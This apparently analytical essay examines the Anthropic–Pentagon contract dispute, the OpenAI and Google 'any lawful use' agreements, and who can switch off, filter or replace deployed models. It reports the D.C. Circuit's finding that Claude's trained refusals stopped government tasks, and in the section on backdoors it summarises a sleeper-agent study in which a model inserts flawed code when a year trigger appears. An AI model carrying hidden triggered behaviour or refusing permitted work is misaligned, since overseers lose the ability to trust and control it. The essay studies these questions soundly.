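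Anthropic was willing to allow exceptions to its bans, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong vendor. The Pentagon's offers are harder to reconstruct. In a memo to employees that leaked in early March, Amodei wrote that near the end of the negotiations the Pentagon had been ready to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analyzing data acquired in bulk. The memo was angry and gives only one side's account, but if it is accurate, the remaining dispute was over a single phrase, covering a kind of analysis that current law leaves largely unrestricted.

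Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses or be shut out of defense work. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Hegseth carried out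 the threat. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the California court ruled for Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit backed the Pentagon under a different statute. Former US officials have asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

### Does a use limit amount to a veto?

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael as concluding from the dispute that the military's rules and policies cannot be in the hands of a single company. There is a good practical case for this. Military software may combine models from several developers, and a commander cannot keep track of each company's definition of mass surveillance. Voters also cannot remove a chief executive whose definition they dislike.

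Anthropic did not have a veto over the Pentagon's decisions, because it could not stop them. It could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor switch the model off. Under the two bans, the Pentagon gave up two uses of one product but kept every lawful power it had, including the power to conduct surveillance with another company's model.

The Pentagon has more reason to fear a supplier's terms if it cannot easily replace that supplier's product. Toh and Mullins wrote in October 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and cited reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the natural remedy is to have more suppliers, which Trump also ordered in June, and this would work whether or not each supplier sets limits.

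The clause also leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice, executive branch lawyers decide first, often in secret. A court may consider the question years later, if someone can show that the program affected them. From 2006, the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under secret court orders. In May 2015, a federal appeals court held that the statute behind those orders had never authorized the program. For nearly nine years, a company supplying software for the program under an "any lawful use" clause would have had only the government's word that the use was legal. After the ruling, it could technically have said that the NSA had been in breach from the start.

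### Anthropic's two arguments

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about weapons than their statements suggested. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and the Pentagon's own directive requires that a weapon be shown to work in realistic conditions before troops use it. They disagreed about who should certify that a weapon meets that standard. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before deployment and could reasonably argue that a vendor's ban adds little to a competent test. Hegseth weakened that argument with a January memorandum that told officials to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed and created a board to remove requirements not set by statute. The memorandum gave vendors some reason to want their own limits in writing.

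However, a limit based on reliability should change as the models do. If the objection is that today's Claude makes too many mistakes, the contract should state how many are acceptable and who measures them. Otherwise the vendor alone decides when the ban ends, which is close to what Hegseth complained about. Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", an objection that may be sincere but that no test result could resolve.

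Amodei's claim that surveillance law is out of date is well supported. An agency that profiled a whole city would be relying on rules that Congress and the courts wrote in the 1970s and 1980s for wiretaps, paper records and human analysts. The Pentagon's best reply is that Congress knows about the purchases and has chosen not to stop them. That is true, and it is a fair argument against a company making the choice instead, but it does not oblige the company to do the work. Anthropic was only declining to sell a tool for the analysis, not asking a court to forbid it.

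### Which companies accepted

By July 2025, four companies had Pentagon agreements for AI work: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By January 2026, the Pentagon was planning to put xAI's model, Grok, on its classified and unclassified networks (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). Press reports in February said xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work.

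OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic on February 27. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but published three limits, on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Google's deal for classified work followed in April, also with stated limits. Toh and Mullins judge that the agreements after the break appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. How much more depends on the wording of OpenAI's and Google's limits, because a limit that only restates existing law still allows "any lawful use".

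The full list may be longer. Claw Times, a news aggregator, counted seven companies with "any lawful use" contracts, covering classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the contracts, and an aggregator's count is weak evidence that all seven companies agreed to the same terms.

Someone in the Pentagon may also have made an exception for one Anthropic model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a program to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and it later gave government partners access. The district court cited news reports that the NSA had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose chief information officer had ordered all Anthropic products off its systems only a month earlier.

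The deployment does not show that the NSA negotiated to avoid the clause, because the court's account does not include the terms. Anthropic was providing some of its help to national security customers for free, and Hegseth's order applies to contracts under which the Pentagon buys AI services, so the NSA may not have had a purchase contract that needed the clause. The two sides also had little reason to fight over the bans in this case, because finding and fixing software flaws involves neither autonomous killing nor mass surveillance.

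## Limits tied to existing law: the OpenAI and Google agreements

OpenAI and Google both accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard, and both say they kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. For its limits, OpenAI mostly cited laws and policies that already bind the Pentagon. Google reportedly agreed only to a statement of what its models are not intended for. A limit that forbids only what the law already forbids gives the vendor little beyond a contract claim when the government breaks the law.

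### OpenAI's first version

OpenAI published two paragraphs of its agreement with the Pentagon on February 28, 2026, the day after they reached it. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or make other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. Intelligence work that handles private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other listed authorities. It may not include "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

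Each of these limits goes only as far as an existing rule. Directive 3000.09 sets no fixed minimum of human judgment, and a weapon that complied with the directive would probably comply with OpenAI's clause too. An agency that follows its own surveillance procedures can say that its monitoring is not "unconstrained". Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out that the text covered only private information, although critics say that public information can also support mass surveillance.

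The Pentagon can also change its own policies. OpenAI says that the agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must therefore keep to the current standards even if it later loosens them. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote on X that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law on the day of signing.

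The published words do not fix the law at the date of signing, as Howard and Versweyveld argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026). The only dated reference is to the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing that they read as describing the directive rather than promising to follow it. The clause on human control has no date. Parties who want to fix the law at signing normally write a "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had signed contracts that required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court took this to include later statutes.

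Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that a freezing clause would hold against the government, because the government cannot sign away its power to make law. This argument is weaker. In one of their main cases, from 1911, a railroad had promised a couple free travel for life, but Congress then made it illegal to keep that promise by banning free passes. If the Pentagon loosened its weapons directive, no law would stop it from honoring a stricter promise to OpenAI. A carefully written freeze might be worth something, at least as a basis for damages, but OpenAI has not shown that it has one. The question has practical importance because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive.

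### The backlash and the amendment

OpenAI announced the deal on a Friday. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose nearly 300 percent on Saturday from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of 9 percent, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. Nearly 900 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, "We will not be divided", which accused the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in. By Monday, March 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced new contract language. He later acknowledged that the deal had been "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

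Tillipman attributes the amendment to this pressure and not to any formal legal review. The timing supports her, as does a comment by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. TechRadar quoted him as saying that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. Brown backed the revised text but added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies. The pressure did not change the weapons clause. An OpenAI robotics manager resigned over the deal the following Saturday, according to an AFP report carried by Space War (2026).

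The first of the amendment's two sentences says that, "consistent with applicable laws", including the Fourth Amendment and FISA, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The second says the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data. This improves on the February text, which did not mention purchased data and banned only "unconstrained" monitoring.

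The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" might simply reinforce the ban, or it might limit the ban to surveillance that the listed laws already prohibit. Tillipman prefers the narrower reading because the rest of the agreement also defines its limits by existing law, which the Pentagon interprets. But the clause's second sentence supports the broader reading because it mentions purchased data. The Pentagon believes it may lawfully buy Americans' data, so there would have been little reason to mention such data in a clause that covered only illegal surveillance.

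Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract also covers foreseeable incidental results. An analyst who asks a model to map a foreign agent's contacts may end up with files on hundreds of Americans without having set out to monitor any of them. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection and regard it as legal. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) recalls that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing in March 2013 that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Edward Snowden's leaks a few months later showed that it routinely did.

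The published text does not define "domestic surveillance." Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he doubted the Pentagon would apply that term to dossiers on private citizens that a model compiled from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political committee that Anthropic partly funds. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are broader, but both suggest following someone over time, and a lawyer could argue that a single query does neither. Tech Policy Press asked OpenAI to explain which forms of mass domestic surveillance it believes the law permits.

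**The intelligence agencies.** OpenAI also says that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that Mulligan's list of these agencies included the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has told Congress that it bought phone location data. But the language OpenAI published does not include this exclusion. Carson did not believe it was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. The exclusion also may not last. Altman said that lifting it would take a "follow-on modification", and Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

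The Pentagon's consent to the amendment is surprising because, according to Axios, it had refused Anthropic's request for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location data from brokers. Days later it accepted a sentence from OpenAI about the same kind of data. Perhaps it gave OpenAI what it had denied Anthropic to keep a supplier after a public quarrel. Or perhaps it reads "deliberate" and "surveillance" so narrowly that it gave up little. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, raised the possibility that OpenAI and the Pentagon understand their contract differently.

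### What the released documents add

OpenAI's page shows no amendment after March 2, but some of the underlying documents have since become public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. They include OpenAI's February 27 amendment to the prototype deal it signed in 2025. The journalist Jack Poulson lists that deal among the Pentagon's other transaction agreements. If that is correct, OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract", but it has not published the term that would give it this right.

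The February 27 document provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. The government blacked out all of the document's "System Oversight" section, which might contain the means of enforcing OpenAI's limits or might contain very little. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, though the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

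Another released document describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work, which "have minimal refusal rates". This would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that it is not providing models with the "guardrails off". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not the final version. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase appears in any active OpenAI contract. These denials may well be true, but outsiders cannot check them because the government redacted all the text under the same heading in the February 27 version.

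### OpenAI's defence and Tillipman's criticism

OpenAI claims that its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. OpenAI relies only partly on the contract's wording for these guardrails. The models run in the cloud and not on weapons or other devices in the field, OpenAI operates its own safety stack (the technical controls around a model), and its security-cleared staff stay involved. Fortune (2026) reported Mulligan as saying that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" but had made the Pentagon define the laws that constrained it. This has some value because an official who wants to stretch the rules has to explain how the new use fits a named statute.

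OpenAI also says that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so the contract only had to make this explicit. That depends on what the two sides meant by "mass domestic surveillance". When an X user asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyze commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". But The Intercept points out that a declassified 2022 intelligence report describes the government, including the Pentagon, collecting this kind of data. If OpenAI's negotiators shared Mulligan's belief, that would explain why they did not ask for a ban on purchased data in the first version of the contract.

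Tillipman's main objection is that OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets and applies, whereas Anthropic reportedly wanted prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI and the Pentagon may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment requires, but Tillipman writes that this lasts only until the government's interpretation changes, and a dispute over the change could take months or years to resolve. She takes the safety stack more seriously, arguing in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* (2026) that OpenAI's control of its own infrastructure might restrict the Pentagon more than the express terms Anthropic asked for. However, the published text does not settle what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use.

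OpenAI does not appear to have answered her directly. Its closest reply is *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, an initiative it announced in August to help public oversight bodies develop the expertise and tools to check how governments use AI. This would help those bodies catch illegal surveillance. But their job is to enforce the law, so they might have no reason to act on a lawful use that breaks only OpenAI's contract.

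### Google's agreement for classified work

Google signed its agreement on April 27, 2026, according to a person cited in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google and a Pentagon official confirmed the deal, which amends an earlier contract. The public knows its wording only through a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify that report but summarized it in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post.

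Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". The parties also agree that Google's system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that such phrasing signals that a use would be unwelcome but does not make it a breach. A drafter who wanted a binding duty would have written "shall not", as in OpenAI's amendment, though Google could argue that the words "the parties agree" create some obligation.

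The condition about human oversight weakens the sentence further. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. As the sentence is written, the condition may also apply to surveillance. If it does, the Pentagon could monitor the whole country and still keep to the stated intention, as long as an official appropriately supervised the model.

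Google's agreement reportedly gives the company no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google would therefore have to remove a technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence, though Bullock cautioned that the unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances.

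The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that Google defended itself to the press by saying it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, and listed work such as logistics, translation and fleet maintenance. Google also said it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but these statements do not limit what the Pentagon may do with the models.

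More than 600 Google employees had urged their chief executive to reject classified work because the company could not know how the military used its models there. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures, but Google signed the deal anyway. In 2018, a similar protest had made Google give up Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. A current researcher said that many colleagues did not know the deal existed. Google also signed after OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and it faced much less public scrutiny than OpenAI had in February.

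### One purchase of location data under three clauses

Suppose an Army command buys a year of phone location data on a million Americans from a broker. The command asks a model to profile each person, listing their home, workplace, place of worship and regular companions. Its lawyers have approved the purchase.

| Clause | Does it forbid the profiling? | Who interprets it first? | When would a breach come to light? |
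|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Almost certainly | The Pentagon, though the ban does not depend on surveillance law | After a leak or an official inquiry |
| OpenAI's amended text | Probably, but the Pentagon has arguments | The Pentagon, which also interprets the laws that the clause cites | Perhaps at once, if OpenAI's monitoring catches the request |
| A bare "any lawful use" clause | No, on the Pentagon's reading of the law | The Pentagon | Only if a court or inspector later finds the profiling illegal |

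Under Anthropic's ban, the command's best argument would be that it was looking for foreign spies, since Anthropic permitted foreign intelligence analysis. A million profiles would make that hard to believe. If the dispute reached court, Anthropic would have to prove only that the profiling was mass surveillance, not that it was illegal. But Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might first learn of the profiles from news reports.

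OpenAI would also have a good case, because its amendment names purchased data and the command asked for the profiles deliberately. The command could reply that analyzing records it already owned is not "surveillance", or that its real targets were foreigners and the Americans were incidental. Each reply relies on a word that the published text doesn't define. If the buyer were the Defense Intelligence Agency, OpenAI could object to any use of the model, provided the contract really does exclude intelligence agencies. OpenAI's practical advantage is that the request would pass through systems it runs, so it has some chance of noticing.

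If the contract had only an "any lawful use" clause, the vendor would have no contractual grounds to complain, even if one of its engineers saw the profiles. An engineer who objected would have to go to Congress or the press, and secrecy rules might prevent even that.

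## Who can stop, change or override a deployed model

Noticing a forbidden use, as OpenAI might in the location-data example, helps only if someone can then stop the model. During the Anthropic dispute, both sides argued over whether the company had a "kill switch", a phrase that can refer to four different powers. The vendor may be able to cut off the customer's access or change the model. The model may refuse a request because of how the vendor trained it. The government may be able to halt the system. A contract can grant a party one of these powers when it has no technical means of using it, or deny it a power that it has in practice.

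### Four powers in one phrase

A vendor's right to cut off access usually comes from its license or usage policy. A vendor that wants to use this right against a federal agency will probably have to negotiate for it, because contractors have a duty to keep working during a dispute. The vendor also needs technical access to enforce the right. If it runs the servers, it can block further requests by canceling the customer's credentials. If the model runs on a network the vendor cannot access, it can only ask the customer to stop.

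Changes to a deployed model can be hard to notice, because a company that runs its own service can release a new version overnight under the same product name, or keep the model and tighten the filters around it. The standard commercial clause requires both sides to agree in writing to any change in the contract's terms, but whether a new version counts as such a change depends on how the contract describes the product. An agency that wants to keep using the model it tested needs a term that fixes the version and requires notice before the vendor replaces it. Trump's June memorandum made a similar rule government policy for systems the military depends on, but officials still have to write it into contracts.

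A model can refuse requests without a contract clause allowing it to. Its refusals come from training and are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so they remain wherever the model is deployed. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's decision on one of the Pentagon's two designations, describes how Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons and trains it to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm. Claude can therefore refuse a request on a classified network, where nobody at Anthropic can see the request. An "any lawful use" clause does not remove these refusals, though it may give the customer grounds to complain about them. The GSA's first draft clause for civilian agencies went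 further and would have banned refusals based on a vendor's own policies.

The government has the broadest contractual power to stop a system. It can terminate a contract for convenience, and many FAR contracts also let it issue a stop-work order, which normally suspends the work for up to 90 days. Anthropic lists these powers in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) to argue that the Pentagon could have dropped Claude without declaring the company a supply chain risk. An agency that controls its own network can also easily block a system itself. After Trump's order of February 27, three agencies acted without needing Anthropic's help. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

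A purchasing contract lets an agency stop its own use of a model, but not everyone else's. To stop other people's use, the government needs some other authority, and in June 2026 it used export controls. Anthropic shut off its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on June 12 after the administration imposed the controls, according to Masnick, who edits the blog Techdirt. He writes that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about it. Developers in India lost the models overnight, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute ended some weeks later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The administration could get the models switched off quickly because Anthropic controlled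 access to them, and a government may order any vendor with such control to do the same.

### Three ways to run the model

Most of these powers depend on where the model runs and who runs it.

| | Vendor's own cloud | Classified cloud run by another company | Weights on government machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Commercial Claude; OpenAI's Pentagon service, by OpenAI's account | Claude Gov on partner platforms | A copy that Anthropic gives the Pentagon directly; a downloaded Llama model |
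| Who can see prompts? | The vendor, within any limits in the contract | The Pentagon, and the operator if its contract allows; not Anthropic | The government |
| What can block a request? | The vendor's filters; trained refusals | Trained refusals; any filters that the operator or the Pentagon runs | Trained refusals; any filters that the government adds |
| Who can replace the model? | The vendor, unless the contract fixes a version | The operator and the Pentagon, once the vendor supplies a new model | The government, if it gets a new model or may retrain the old one |
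| Who can switch it off? | The vendor; the government can block its own users | The operator or the Pentagon | The government |

OpenAI's cloud-only design belongs in the first column because OpenAI runs the safety stack. According to Tillipman's summary of the company's account, OpenAI can run and update the stack's classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. OpenAI has not said publicly who owns the classified servers. If another company owns them, it may also be able to switch the service off.

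Anthropic had much less control over its classified deployments. Its role ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not access or operate any classifiers or other monitoring tools once Claude was running on a partner's platform. It could influence the model only before the handover, when it trained Claude Gov to handle classified documents that the commercial version might refuse to work with.

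Holding the model's weights gives the government the most control. It can keep a copy running even if the vendor objects, and with enough skill and computing power it may be able to retrain the model to stop refusing requests. But the government may not have the right to modify the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it intellectual property rights before it can modify and upgrade military AI systems. A license to run a model may not cover retraining it, and a company whose main asset is its weights has good reason to withhold that right.

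### The evidence on backdoors and remote shutdown

The Pentagon's technical case against Anthropic rests on a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets it out, the memorandum makes three claims about what Anthropic could do to Claude:

- Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation.
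- Claude could drift, meaning that it would "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic.
- The Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Michael feared a shutdown partly because of the remark an Anthropic executive had made to a contractor about a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on the appeals court's opinion, quotes him as writing that the episode raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Press reports that Anthropic put in the record connect the remark to the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael did not explain how Anthropic would have stopped anything. The district court found no description in the administrative record, even in outline, of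 a technical means of disabling Claude or a possible backdoor.

Anthropic answered with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads its public sector business. He said that a deployed Claude model is static and "cannot degrade or change on its own", which rules out drift as Michael described it. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model after deployment. It also cannot send a patch, as a seller of ordinary software would, because changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one completely. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model by comparing its behavior with model baselines and human responses. The record contains no explanation of why these tests would fail to reveal drift or hidden biases.

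It looks settled that Anthropic had no way to shut down Claude remotely in the Pentagon's classified systems. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it, but the Pentagon controlled the systems and could have produced a network log or an engineer to contradict Ramasamy. It produced neither, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing for one of their own arguments. By August they had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to Claude after deployment, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

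The evidence about hidden behavior is weaker, because a model can contain a backdoor without any connection to the company that trained it. Anthropic researchers showed this in January 2024 by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived later safety training, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic put such a backdoor into Claude Gov, but a "static" model would keep any backdoor it already had.

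### The next version

During the lawsuits, the government shifted its argument from what Anthropic could do to the copy of the model in use to what it could put into the next one. At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, recorded by Parloff (2026), Justice Department lawyer James Harlow said that each update gave Anthropic a new opportunity to slip in a guardrail that it might not disclose. He argued that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that the factory built it to specification, but cannot do that with a frontier model. Judge Rita Lin asked whether drones were so different, since any shipment might contain a software component that made them self-destruct. Harlow replied that AI models were far larger and more opaque than hardware or traditional software.

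Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, called the change of argument strong evidence of pretext, because Emil Michael's memorandum had been mainly about control after deployment. The change is relevant to whether the Pentagon acted in good faith, but the new argument could still be correct.

The appeals court accepted the new argument. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", and the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had signaled this reasoning in May, when he said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic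 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different copies of Claude. If the Pentagon installs a version in January, Anthropic can do nothing to it during an operation in March, and it will answer in December exactly as it did in January. By December, though, rival models will be much better, and the January version will contain no information about the intervening year. To use Anthropic's newest model, the Pentagon has to accept whatever refusals Anthropic has trained into it. Hegseth's target of using new models within 30 days of release makes this a frequent problem.

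This influence is real but falls far short of a kill switch. If Anthropic delivered a version that refused to help with targeting, the Pentagon's tests would very likely reveal it, since refusals on common tasks are easy to find. The Pentagon could then keep the old version and look for another supplier. It would lose time and perhaps some capability, but the software would not fail in the middle of a battle. A rare or deliberately hidden refusal would be more dangerous. On that risk, Anthropic's lawyers sensibly replied that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

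The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once. Its concern does not depend on sabotage, because a refusal made in good faith can ruin an urgent task as thoroughly as a malicious one. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI, Google and xAI could also change how they train their models, and agreeing to lawful-use terms does not alter the weights. Judge Katsas raised the concern that "the model is unpredictable", which Axios notes is not unique to Anthropic. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the difference between Anthropic and the others was trust, and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

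Contract terms could address much of this. The vendor could promise to disclose each change in what the model refuses, to give the Pentagon a fixed period to test a new version, and to let it keep using the old one in the meantime. These terms would not reveal a deliberately hidden backdoor, but they would make it a clear breach to hide a guardrail like the one Harlow described. The court record shows no sign that the Pentagon considered such terms before it designated Anthropic. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

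### When a filter blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's safety stack can interrupt lawful work, which Anthropic's two bans could not do because they were only written terms. Suppose a Pentagon analyst lawfully asks an OpenAI model to work out, from intercepted messages, how close a militant group is to producing a nerve agent, and a filter meant to keep people from making chemical weapons blocks the request. OpenAI and the Pentagon would both regard this as a mistake, and one of OpenAI's cleared engineers could presumably fix it. The main harm would be the delay, as it was with the CDC's blocked prompts.

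The harder case is a filter that works as OpenAI intended but blocks a use the Pentagon's lawyers consider legal. For example, it might block the profiling of a million Americans from purchased location data because OpenAI considers that a breach of its surveillance limit. Tillipman asks whether the safety stack provision or the lawful-use clause would control, and regards the question as unresolved.

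Both sides can cite the published terms on whether OpenAI's safeguards may block a lawful use. The Pentagon can point to "all lawful purposes". OpenAI can reply that the same sentence requires the use to be consistent with established safety protocols, and that it has kept "full discretion" over its safeguards. OpenAI has the stronger argument, because permission to use a product for any lawful purpose is not a promise that the product will perform every lawful task. A truck buyer may drive anywhere the law allows, but cannot sue because the truck fails to cross a river. The Pentagon's best answer would be that OpenAI is intervening to block tasks the model could otherwise perform. A drafter could settle the matter in one sentence, either by promising that no filter will block a use the Pentagon certifies as lawful or by stating that the filters prevail.

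Google's agreement, as reported, comes close to the first solution because Google must help adjust its filters when the government asks. Hegseth's January memorandum also supports that solution, since Tillipman reads its objection to usage policies as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The memorandum matters less for OpenAI's existing contract than for what the Pentagon will demand in the next one.

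In practice the filter would prevail at first, because it is already running and the Pentagon has no access to it. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to keep it in place. If OpenAI kept it, the Pentagon could terminate the agreement or threaten the company with the same treatment it gave Anthropic. Altman seems to understand that he is relying on the Pentagon's patience. He told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would be willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

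Tillipman also writes that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it "eliminates the risk of mid-operation disablement". That may be true of the legal wording, which leaves interpretation to the Pentagon, but it is hard to reconcile with the technology. OpenAI says it runs and updates filters that military requests pass through, so it could stop a request during an operation. Anthropic could not do this, although the Pentagon excluded it for fear that it would. OpenAI's design also seems to conflict with Trump's June policy that no company should have the capability to prevent the use of a system the military depends on. Perhaps the Pentagon has a way to bypass the filters, in which case the term allowing this may be in the "System Oversight" section that the government blacked out.

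### The government's duty to be able to stop

The worry so far has been that someone will switch off a system the military needs, but the military also has to be able to switch off its own system when it goes wrong. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI commit it to keeping the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for trained operators to turn a weapon's autonomous functions on and off. The Pentagon can revise both documents on its own, and neither specifies what a contract with an AI company must contain.

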